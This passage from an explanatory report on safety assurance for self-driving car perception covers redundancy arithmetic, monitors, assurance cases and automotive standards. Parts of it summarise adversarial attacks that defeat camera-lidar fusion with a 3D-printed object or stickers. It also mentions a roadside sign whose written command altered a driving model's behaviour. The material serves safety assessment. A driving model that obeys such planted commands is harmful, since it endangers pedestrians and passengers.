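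| Make a separate security claim | A list of credible attacks and evidence about each | A failure probability without attacks, and resistance to the attacks listed |

The separate claim is probably the most defensible of these, because it doesn't require anyone to invent a probability that someone will attack the car. But nobody can add it to a failure rate and compare the total with the rate for human drivers. A regulator who accepts it has to judge whether the list of attacks is long enough, and a newly published attack could make the claim out of date even if the car and its software haven't changed.

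## Can other sensors and monitors make up for the vision component?

Engineers add other sensors and monitors to a car so that the vision component doesn't have to meet the safety requirement alone. In the worked example, the car is allowed to miss one pedestrian in two million encounters, and a tester needs six million encounters without a miss to support that figure. Suppose a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can also find the pedestrian. If the vision and lidar channels fail independently, each is allowed to miss one pedestrian in about 1,400, because 1,400 squared is about two million. Testers would then need around 5,200 encounters without a miss for each channel.

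Designers have several such additions to choose from:

| Addition | What it receives | What it decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Reflections of its own laser pulses | Where solid surfaces are | Fog scatters the light, or dirt blocks part of the view |
| Radar | Reflections of its own radio waves | How far away objects are and how fast they move | Echoes off other surfaces create ghost objects |
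| Second network | The same camera image or another one | Whether a pedestrian is there | It makes the same mistakes as the first network |
| Simple safety channel | Usually a distance and a closing speed | Whether to brake hard | It brakes too late, or relies on the faulty detector |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | The image or the network's internal values | Whether to trust the detector | It trusts a wrong answer or rejects a right one |
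| Fallback stop | An alarm from another part of the car | Where and how to stop | The alarm is late, or the car can't see a safe place to stop |

A simple channel is attractive because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It can brake for any solid object ahead without having to recognise a pedestrian. But it can still depend on the learned detector for its input. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, describe a self-parking car whose emergency brake acts when the car's learned detector reports an obstacle nearby, so the brake won't act for a pedestrian the detector misses.

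### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two channels each miss a pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁴. If they fail independently, both miss her with probability 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as very heavy snow. The probability that both miss her is then

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸

which is about 100 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so making the other failures rarer would hardly help.

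*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a more general formula. If each of two channels fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the probability that both fail is about ρp + p². By the paper's most favourable estimate, testing a car's perception directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion.

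An engineer therefore needs evidence that the correlation ρ is low. An estimate of ρ from n encounters has a standard error of about 1/√n. To keep the benefit of redundancy, ρ must be no larger than about p, which is one in 1,400 in the pedestrian example. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 5.4 million encounters. That is nearly as many as testing the whole car directly would take, so redundancy alone doesn't make the car's safety easier to prove, even if it makes the car much safer.

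The designer also has to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. In the table, each channel misses a pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁴ and reports an obstacle on an empty stretch of road with probability 10⁻³.

| The car brakes if | Misses, independent channels | Misses, 1% shared by all channels | Brakes for nothing, independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only channel reports an obstacle | 10⁻⁴ | – | 10⁻³ |
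| Either of two does | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Both of two do | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| At least two of three do | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With two channels, the designer can reduce misses or needless braking, but not both. A third channel reduces both, except for misses that all three share.

### Do learned models fail together?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small image classifiers. For handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks were trained on the same images and about 0.58 when they were trained on different ones. For small colour photographs, it fell from about 0.74 to 0.65. Giving the two networks different structures barely changed the correlation.

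At a correlation of 0.58, two letter classifiers that each err on about 10 percent of images would both be wrong on about 6.5 percent, compared with about 1 percent if they were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

These are weak networks on easy tasks, and some of their shared errors may come from illegible letters. The correlation could be lower for good detectors, but it could also be just as high, because the images they still miss after careful training are probably hard for any network.

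Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested full object detectors on 2,000 simulated driving scenes. They calculated coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector handled correctly, and counted false detections as errors too. Coverage was 80.6 percent for one detector alone, 90.3 percent for the same detector using five cameras spread over 1.2 metres, and 95.6 percent for five different detectors sharing one camera.

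Different networks therefore helped more than extra cameras of the same kind. But all five failed together on 4.4 percent of objects. If each had the first detector's error rate and erred independently, the figure would be about 0.03 percent. The choice of networks also mattered. Two versions of the YOLO detector together covered 84.5 percent, while FCOS and SSD, whose designs differ from each other, covered 92.9 percent.

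Coverage is the upper limit for any voting rule, and real rules do worse because the votes don't show which detector is right. Requiring all five networks to agree lowered the mean average precision from 0.522 for the single detector to 0.410. A majority vote among four networks gave 0.609, and adding the fifth lowered it to 0.559.

An attacker can make shared failures much more common than they are in ordinary driving. Patterns that fool one camera network often fool others, although the earlier tests on cars now on sale suggest that they rarely transfer to a manufacturer's own network. A second network is therefore a useful defence only against patterns that don't fool it too.

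### Do sensors fail together?

Cameras, lidar and radar have different physical weaknesses. Darkness impairs cameras but not lidar or radar, which emit their own signals. Radar works well in bad weather, while fog weakens both camera images and lidar returns.

The sensors can still fail from the same causes. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Vibration can shift any of the three sensors out of alignment, and a software fault can lose or delay the data from any of them. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds such faults to recorded data, including lidar delays of up to 0.8 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in that time, so the lidar would show the pedestrian 11 metres farther away than she is. Their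 work does not show how often these faults occur.

Strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* found that this significantly increased safety violations.

How the software combines the sensor data also matters. In a typical fused design, one network or set of rules merges the data from every sensor into a single picture of the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that the sensors in such a car are redundant but not independent, because the software expects all of them to work. The alternative is one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car on its own.

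Experiments on fused detectors support part of this argument. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports a mean average precision of 68.3 percent without the front camera image, and explains that fused detectors rely mainly on lidar. Such a detector tolerates losing a camera well, but losing the lidar is more serious. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that driving systems with fused perception tolerated lidar faults poorly.

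### An object that neither sensor detects

An attacker can fool more than one sensor at once, which weakens fusion as a defence. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that one 3D-printed object can fool both the camera and LiDAR. They tested three types of object against the fusion software in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, using 100 recorded driving scenes for each type. The attack succeeded more than 91 percent of the time.

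In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. In physical tests with a lidar mounted on a real vehicle, the lidar software missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. Cao and colleagues tested the camera and lidar together only in a miniature scene, where both missed the object at 85 to 90 percent of the positions.

The attackers had full knowledge of the fusion software, which would be harder to get for a commercial car. Objects designed to fool one fusion algorithm also fooled another about 75 percent of the time. If a car ran both algorithms and stopped when either detected the object, the second would therefore prevent only about a quarter of these attacks.

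The experiments don't show what would happen if the car also had a sensor that the attack did not target, such as a radar connected to a separate emergency brake. Cao and colleagues doubt this would be enough and cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60 percent of the time. Even at that failure rate, a separate brake would still make the car much safer than having no backup.

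### Missed alarms, false alarms and time

A run-time monitor checks the vision component while the car is driving. Some monitors flag images unlike the training data, and others check inside the network for signs that it has missed something. *TRIM*, for example, follows the internal values of a lidar detector over several frames. Without such a monitor, the planning software receives no sign that a pedestrian has been missed.

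Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a monitor. A tester also needs to know what share of the detector's failures the monitor misses (missed alarms), how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong (false alarms), and how much time the car has left to respond after an alarm.

Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. For the car to miss only one in two million, the monitor may overlook only one in 2,000 of the detector's misses. By the failure-free rule, a tester would have to see the monitor catch 6,000 misses in a row to support that rate. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting 6,000 misses takes six million encounters, exactly as many as testing a car without the monitor for the same one-in-two-million rate. Testers could stage difficult encounters to collect misses faster, but these would have to resemble the misses that happen on the road.

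False alarms are a problem even for a very good monitor, because real misses are rare. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second, with one false alarm per million decisions, raises a false alarm about every 28 hours. If the car has a dangerous encounter every ten hours, as assumed earlier, the detector misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. The monitor therefore raises about 360 false alarms for every real miss.

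If the car brakes hard each time, it may cause more rear-end crashes than it prevents frontal ones. A monitor that discards suspicious detections can instead reject detections of real people, as SMIRK's out-of-distribution check did.

*TRIM* (2026) reports how many false alarms accompany each of several targets for the share of misses caught, so a designer can choose a balance. It also reports that following the detector over time distinguished failures better than looking at a single frame, but waiting for more frames takes time. With the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the car has 1.4 seconds before it must react, and a monitor that needs five frames at 10 images per second uses half a second of that. If the alarm arrives when she is 15 metres away instead of 21, the car hits her at about 32 km/h.

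False alarms are easier to accept if the car slows down instead of braking hard. If it slows from 50 to 40 km/h when the monitor's output is uncertain, its stopping distance falls from 21 to about 14 metres. It would then have 2.3 seconds, or 23 frames instead of 13, to detect a pedestrian 40 metres away. The car could keep hard braking for cases where another sensor confirms the obstacle.

A fallback stop is the strongest response to an alarm, but it isn't always safe. Stopping in a motorway lane or a tunnel creates a new hazard. Pulling over is safer, but the car must first detect whether the hard shoulder is free, perhaps with the same cameras that caused the alarm.

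### Using the weather to judge the camera

A network can be confident and wrong, so its own confidence score is an unreliable warning. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore combine the network's uncertainty with measurements of the operational design domain, such as rain, fog, light and the car's speed. They start from the hazard of a missed object, trace the conditions that could contribute to it, and link them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. When sensors detect heavy rain, the calculated confidence in the detector can fall even if the detector's output hasn't changed.

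This is a sensible way to use what engineers already know about bad weather. However, the initial probabilities come largely from expert judgement, and the system is a proof of concept whose missed and false alarms still need to be measured. Its published example of domain limits, learned from simulations, also needs checking, because one rule places a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather, with suitable light and visibility, inside the domain and another places it outside.

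Miao and colleagues go further and correct the perception output while the car is driving. Their method calculates a set of states from a perception contract and makes the car act on the most dangerous one. They tried three steering controllers, and without the correction each was unsafe in 15 scenarios, all in bad weather. The correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

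The safety proof requires the calculated set of states always to include the true one. In tests on new data, Miao and colleagues found that the set included the true state 91.2 percent of the time. At ten estimates a second, it would miss the true state almost once a second on average. Many of those errors would be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover any of them.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

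Tesla is the best-known advocate of relying on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive by sight, so cameras and a good enough network should be sufficient. In August 2025 he added that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to use when their readings conflict. Cameras are also cheap enough for a manufacturer to fit to every car it sells.

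The comparison with human sight shows that images contain enough information to drive as well as people do, but not that current networks can extract it. Regulators may also want a car to be much safer than a human driver. Low sun and fog can affect every camera on the car at once, and in 2024 the US road safety agency opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's system in poor visibility.

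The point about disagreement has some experimental support. When Nagao and Machida combined five camera views, all three voting rules they tried lowered the mean average precision, from 0.522 to between 0.308 and 0.387, partly because they scored every view against the objects visible from the central camera. But removing a lidar that disagrees with the camera only removes a sign that the camera might be wrong, without correcting the camera's errors. A car with three different sensors can often resolve the disagreement by majority vote.

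Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu combine cameras with lidar. They argue that lidar measures distance directly, while a camera has to infer it, and that different sensors seldom fail for the same reason. Waymo's cars have had 83 percent fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, so a car with several sensors can be very safe. How much of the improvement comes from lidar is unclear, because Waymo's software, maps and choice of streets also differ from those of its competitors. A fair test would compare the same car on the same streets with and without lidar, but none of the studies described here does this.

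The design with several sensors seems to have the stronger assurance case, because there are good physical reasons to expect its sensors to fail at different times. Its makers still can't claim a figure such as 10⁻⁸ without evidence about shared failures. A camera-only manufacturer could narrow the gap by excluding fog and low sun from the operational design domain, but the car would then have to recognise those conditions in time, using the same cameras that those conditions affect.

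## How do the numbers become an argument for safety?

The developers of a pedestrian detector may have a coverage percentage, a robustness certificate, an estimated failure probability and a missed-alarm rate for its monitor. None of these figures shows by itself that the car is safe enough to sell. In an assurance case, the developers argue from the figures to that conclusion and state the assumptions behind each step, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

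Safety cases grew partly out of dissatisfaction with fixed rules. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces them to a British committee of the 1970s, which found that prescribing particular safety measures encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Britain then began to require operators to assess their own risks, choose suitable controls, and explain in a safety case why those controls were adequate.

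### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually write an assurance case in one of two notations. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is something like a test report or a proof, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, list five standard steps for building one:

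- concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "detects pedestrians reliably" with a maximum miss rate;
- decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as day and night;
- substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one, such as the same camera on a test rig;
- calculation derives one value from others;
- evidence incorporation attaches a result that directly supports a claim.

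Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents much the same content in a diagram. Claims become "goals", evidence becomes "solutions", and a "strategy" explains how a goal divides into smaller ones. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own shapes, so a reader can find them quickly. A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

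### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learned components, is meant to be used alongside development. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for developers' own claims and evidence.

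| Stage | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements; results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; checks on all three |
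| 4. Learning | Development and internal test data | A trained model; a log of design choices; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model and the verification data | Test results and, where possible, proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; details of the car's hardware and software | A log of assumptions; integration test results; plans for monitoring |

In the worked example, the developers of the stop sign detector whose thresholds appeared earlier use stage 2 to list six conditions that could affect it: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. Each condition has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. Stage 3 calls for images of every combination that can occur. The developers find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. These fill the gap in the data, but they support a claim about how the detector performs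 in real rain only if the synthetic rain is realistic.

In stage 4, the developers train many models and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. The chosen model's score is probably a little too high, because some models do well on a particular test set by luck. Stage 5 therefore uses data that the development team has not seen.

The stage 5 data should be deliberately difficult, with extra images of fog, low light and partly hidden signs. This helps find faults, but the resulting error rate does not estimate the error rate on the road. To use the failure-free testing rule, the developers would need another set of images, sampled at random from the operational profile.

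Stage 6 checks that the model still works in the car. In the example, the car's small computer needs a compressed version of the network with less precise parameters, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also plan for problems they did not foresee. When hospitals began using a prostate cancer system assured with AMLAS, staff discovered hazards missing from the original analysis, and its developers had to return to stage 1.

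AMLAS is good at showing developers what they have to justify but less helpful on how strong the evidence must be. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics for the safety requirements as an open question. Burton likewise argues that safety engineers have published argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine-learning researchers have improved individual metrics without showing that this leads to acceptable safety.

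### An argument for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the car also has a lidar, so the camera side is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,400, as in the earlier calculation. The top claim is that, within the operational design domain, the detector misses a pedestrian and the monitor fails to raise a timely alarm for no more than one pedestrian in 1,400. To meet this limit, the developers allow the detector to miss one pedestrian in 140 and the monitor to overlook one in ten of those misses.

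| Claim | Evidence | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of one in 1,400 is strict enough | Hazard analysis and lidar tests | The camera and lidar rarely miss the same pedestrian |
| The tests include the conditions the car will meet | Coverage of all 160 pairs of listed conditions | The list includes every condition that matters |
| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 140 | 420 encounters without a miss | The encounters are independent and drawn from the operational profile |
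| The monitor gives a timely alarm for at least nine misses in ten | Alarms for 29 detector misses out of 29 | The misses in the test resemble those on the road |
| The car runs the network that was tested | Integration tests and code analysis | Every update triggers new tests |
| No sticker below a stated size hides a pedestrian within 30 metres | Certificates for a representative sample of images | Attackers use stickers within that size |

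The sticker certificates support a separate claim about security. The other five claims support the top claim.

Multiplying the miss rate by the monitor's failure rate gives one in 1,400, even if the monitor tends to fail on difficult images, because its failure rate refers only to pedestrians the detector missed. But each test gives 95 percent confidence, so the combined figure is guaranteed only 90 percent confidence. At one miss in 140 encounters, collecting the 29 misses would take about 4,100 encounters, so testers would probably stage them and have to defend the assumption that staged misses are realistic.

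Coverage and random testing compensate for each other's weaknesses. If thick fog occurs in one encounter in 1,000, a random sample of 420 encounters has a 66 percent chance of including no thick fog. Testers must include fog to meet the coverage requirement, though a single foggy test provides little evidence about the miss rate in fog.

The claim about the running software is easy to neglect when attention is on the network. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed YOLO's code and found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. They also found that missing checks could let the program load wrong but plausible parameters. A detector with those parameters could behave quite differently from the one that passed the tests.

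### Where a robustness result carries too much

A detector's output can be certified against tiny pixel changes and still be wrong, so the certificate does not show that the detector rarely misses pedestrians. Developers who have only this certificate may be tempted to use it as evidence that it does, which is the weakest step in many robustness arguments.

The step from numbers to a safety argument is easy to miss because "robustness" can refer to different properties. In the AMLAS example, the robustness requirement is that the detector's mean average precision stays at or above 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and the other listed conditions. A pixel certificate is also described as showing robustness, but it concerns a different property. The AMLAS pattern for verification includes a box where developers must justify that the property they proved represents the intent of the safety requirement.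 That box is probably the most important one for a reviewer to read.

The strength of the evidence can also be estimated. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend measures such as

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. The ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose C is that no poster or sticker of a realistic size can hide a pedestrian. An assessor might judge that 30 percent of detectors with this property would earn a certificate for tiny pixel changes, and that 25 percent of detectors without it would too. The ratio is 1.2, so an assessor who began at 50 percent should move only to 55 percent. If the corresponding figures for a sticker certificate were 60 and 5 percent, the ratio would be 12 and her confidence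 would rise to 92 percent. These inputs are invented, but having to choose them makes the assessor ask whether the evidence would have looked much the same for an unsafe detector.

Burton calls the inference from such metrics to acceptable safety a "leap of faith", which developers should make as small as possible by showing that the measured property is correlated with dangerous failures. Dangerous failures could even become more frequent as pixel robustness improves, since adversarial training made the detector on the small wheeled robot described earlier much less accurate.

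### Confidence in the whole argument

Even if every step is sound, an assessor may doubt some of the premises. Suppose an argument needs five premises and she is 95 percent confident in each. In the worst case, the five doubts never overlap, so they add up:

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

If the premises are independent, her confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. Confidence falls quickly in longer arguments. With 150 premises at 99 percent each, it is 22 percent if they are independent, and the worst-case calculation gives a lower bound of zero.

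A single probability doesn't show whether doubt comes from evidence against the premise or from a lack of evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates the two by letting the assessor leave part of her judgement uncommitted. Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, expresses the same idea by giving belief, disbelief and uncertainty values that add up to one. In the table, an assessor who splits the uncommitted 6 percent evenly between belief and disbelief gets back to a single probability of 95 percent.

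| Method | Judgement of each premise | Result for all five premises |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, worst case | 95% | At least 75% |
| Probability, independent premises | 95% | 77% |
| Dempster-Shafer, independent premises | 92% for, 2% against, 6% uncommitted | Between 66% and 90% |
| Subjective logic, independent premises | Belief 0.92, disbelief 0.02, uncertainty 0.06 | Belief 0.66, disbelief 0.10, uncertainty 0.24 |

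A Bayesian network can also represent dependence between premises, but the assessor then has to supply many more probabilities, often with little data.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They found counterexamples showing that nine of the 12 can give implausible results. Ten of the proposals included no empirical assessment, and proponents typically relied on an example where the answer looked reasonable.

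One of the Bayesian techniques shows how such results arise. It calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. If the proof is certainly right and the specification is certainly wrong, equal weights give 50 percent. The result should be close to zero, because the proof shows that the software does the wrong thing.

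Dempster's rule, which combines the opinions of several sources, has a different weakness. A tiny change in the inputs can change the result drastically, which makes the rule a poor basis for deciding whether to put a car on sale. Suppose two investigators try to explain why a detector missed a pedestrian. One gives 99 percent to the pedestrian's umbrella and 1 percent to a camera fault, while the other gives 99 percent to the low sun and 1 percent to a camera fault. The rule assigns 100 percent to a camera fault, because that is the only explanation neither investigator ruled out. If each investigator instead takes 1 percentage point from their main explanation and leaves it uncommitted, the probability of a camera fault drops to 1.5 percent. This example is a version of an old objection by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh.

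Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of the criticism. They used to recommend the two probability calculations in the table, but no longer recommend them for general use, because both give very low confidence in any large argument and hardly reflect its structure. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several subclaims. For example, suppose testing and code analysis would each find a particular flaw with a probability of 90 percent. Treating them as premises that must both succeed gives 81 percent. But either one is enough, so the probability of finding the flaw is at least 90 percent, and 99 percent if they are independent.

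The new method reportedly avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That removes an objection, but it doesn't show that engineers who use the method make better decisions. Graydon and Holloway would want controlled experiments or historical studies as evidence of that.

People also disagree more generally about whether to use numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a number would have helped in planning the Bay of Pigs invasion, when people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather. On this evidence, calculated confidence seems useful for finding weak parts of an argument and comparing ways to improve it, but too fragile to use as a pass mark.

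### Looking for reasons the argument could be wrong

Assurance 2.0, the wider method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, puts calculation last. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. Developers must refute each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

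For the pedestrian detector, a reviewer might propose the defeater that nobody in the test data has an umbrella. The developers would have to add umbrellas to their list of conditions, collect images of people carrying them and test again. Another defeater is that fog could weaken the camera and lidar together. The developers could answer it by testing in fog, or by excluding fog from the operational design domain and showing that the car can recognise it in time.

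This is a better use of a reviewer's effort than debating whether a premise deserves 94 or 96 percent. However, "no credible new information" is a very hard standard to meet on a public road, where the next defeater may be something nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues, who use Assurance 2.0, also list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among its remaining problems. Developers are often the people best placed to find a flaw, but they have the least incentive to look for one.

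### Do assurance cases improve safety?

Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean. Aviation software has a good safety record, but that record doesn't show how much the standards contributed to it. It is similarly hard to tell how much assurance cases improve safety, since companies that write them carefully may also build their products carefully.

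A bad assurance case can fail to prevent an accident. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, so the accident is evidence against complacent safety cases more than against the method.

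SMIRK's published safety case contains a smaller example, the mismatch described earlier, in which the results use a looser limit than the written requirement. The safety case made the mismatch visible, but it was not corrected before publication.

A direct test of assurance cases would be to plant known flaws in a set of projects and compare how many of the flaws reviewers find with and without an assurance case. None of the studies described here does this. For now, the main support for assurance cases is the plausible view that a reviewer can criticise an assumption more easily when someone has written it down.

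### When one network drives the car

The argument for the pedestrian detector requires a separate detector to test, but some newer systems replace the separate stages with a single network that goes from camera images to driving actions. One example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that also accepts instructions in ordinary language and generates commentary on its driving.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for SimLingo. They analysed what could go wrong in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Their top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, in the context of the CARLA driving simulator with a camera as the sensor. They then developed two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse towards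 a pedestrian, and one for accepting safe instructions.

These are real hazards, and a conventional safety case would not cover them. But the argument covers the camera in a single goal, that SimLingo processes camera information properly, and the paper does not break this down in as much detail as the instructions. The argument has no equivalent of a miss rate per pedestrian or a certificate for stickers. Yu and colleagues leave adversarial instructions to future work. The patterns also concern instructions from users, so they don't address the attack described earlier, in which a written command on a roadside sign changed a driving model's behaviour.

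Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, divide the argument for Wayve's single-network system by stage of work instead of by component. Each of the 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars in service, needs claims about its people, machines, methods, materials and environment, and a check on each of those. This gives at least 150 smaller arguments. To show that test planning is adequate, for example, the developers supply the test manager's CV and a report confirming that she is suitably qualified.

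This is process evidence, and a company can collect it for any design. It can show that competent people planned the tests, but someone still has to show how the car performed in them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that developers whose product relies on another company's language model can't control when that company changes it. The evidence would then describe an outdated version.

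An end-to-end design still allows claims about the whole car. Testers can count how often it fails to brake for a pedestrian, and engineers can list hazards and look for defeaters. But they can't divide the allowed failure rate between perception and planning and test each against its share. They also can't apply a perception contract, because the network doesn't have to output the pedestrian's position. Developers could train the network to report pedestrians as an extra output, or use SimLingo's commentary, but the car may still accelerate towards a pedestrian it has correctly reported.

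Engineers could keep more of the original argument by adding a separate emergency brake with its own sensor and a simple rule for when to act. They could set a target miss rate for the brake, test it against that target, and look for failures it shares with the main network. The main network would then need less evidence of its own, although the brake would help only when stopping is the right response.

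## What do certifiers and regulators ask for?

Who judges an assurance case depends on where the car is sold. In the European Union, public authorities test and approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold, a system known as type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley's guide to the latest United Nations rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes both systems. Under self-certification, a manufacturer may not have to defend its evidence until something goes wrong.

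A law binds everyone who sells cars in a country. Committees made up mostly of industry engineers agree on standards, which a company can ignore unless a law or a customer requires them. Most companies follow the main standards anyway, partly because a court may ask after a crash whether they used accepted practice.

None of the standards and laws described here sets a minimum score for adversarial robustness. Several require manufacturers to choose their own measures and targets and justify them.

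### Standards for a learned detector

ISO 26262, the source of the ASIL grades, covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that goes dark because of a loose connector. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, with fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour required at ASIL D. For software, it lists methods of design, coding and testing, and recommends stricter ones at higher ASIL grades.

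In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of these software requirements apply to a model that learns from labelled examples, and proposed new ones where they found gaps. The requirements are fairly easy to apply to the ordinary code around a network, since programmers can still follow coding rules, review each other's work and test the program on the car's own computer. They are harder to apply to the learned parameters, because nobody can review those line by line or check them against a written specification. Methods that examine only the component's inputs and outputs, such as testing it on corrupted images, transfer more easily.

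ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when every part of a system works as designed, as when a detector misses people with large umbrellas. ISO 26262 does not count this as a malfunction. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for a weakness in the design (training images without umbrellas) and the conditions that trigger it (a person with an umbrella in the car's path). They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them, then try to shrink the hazardous groups. The manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable and uses that to set a testing target, such as a number of hours without a failure.

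ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the data, the training, the tests and the assurance argument that connects them. Thresholds such as detecting stop signs in 95 percent of frames come from the BSI's worked example, and another manufacturer could justify different ones.

ISO/TS 5083 applies to the whole automated driving system and, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, gives guidance on design, testing and the period after launch for cars at levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the car drives itself but a person must take over when alerted, and at level 4 it can reach a safe stop without help. The document exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published, so much of today's driving software may fall outside it.

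UL 4600, an American standard, is organised around the safety case. It lists many topics that the developer has to address or justify leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessment. The lists help reviewers notice omissions, but a developer can address every topic and still have a poor detector.

| Standard | Subject | What it means for a pedestrian detector | Numerical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
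| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Follow the software methods for the ASIL grade | For random hardware failures, not for robustness |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction | Find the conditions in which it misses people | None for robustness; the manufacturer sets criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Justify the data, training and tests | None for robustness; the manufacturer derives requirements |
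| ISO/TS 5083 | Whole automated driving system | Show how the detector supports the car's safety | None for robustness |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Address the listed topics and measure performance in service | None for robustness; the developer chooses indicators |

A proposed addition to UN guidance on AI in vehicles would make the depth of AI risk management depend on the ASIL grade and on ISO 21448, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of papers on vehicle regulation. The addition would not specify how large a sticker the detector must withstand.

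### The UN rules of June 2026

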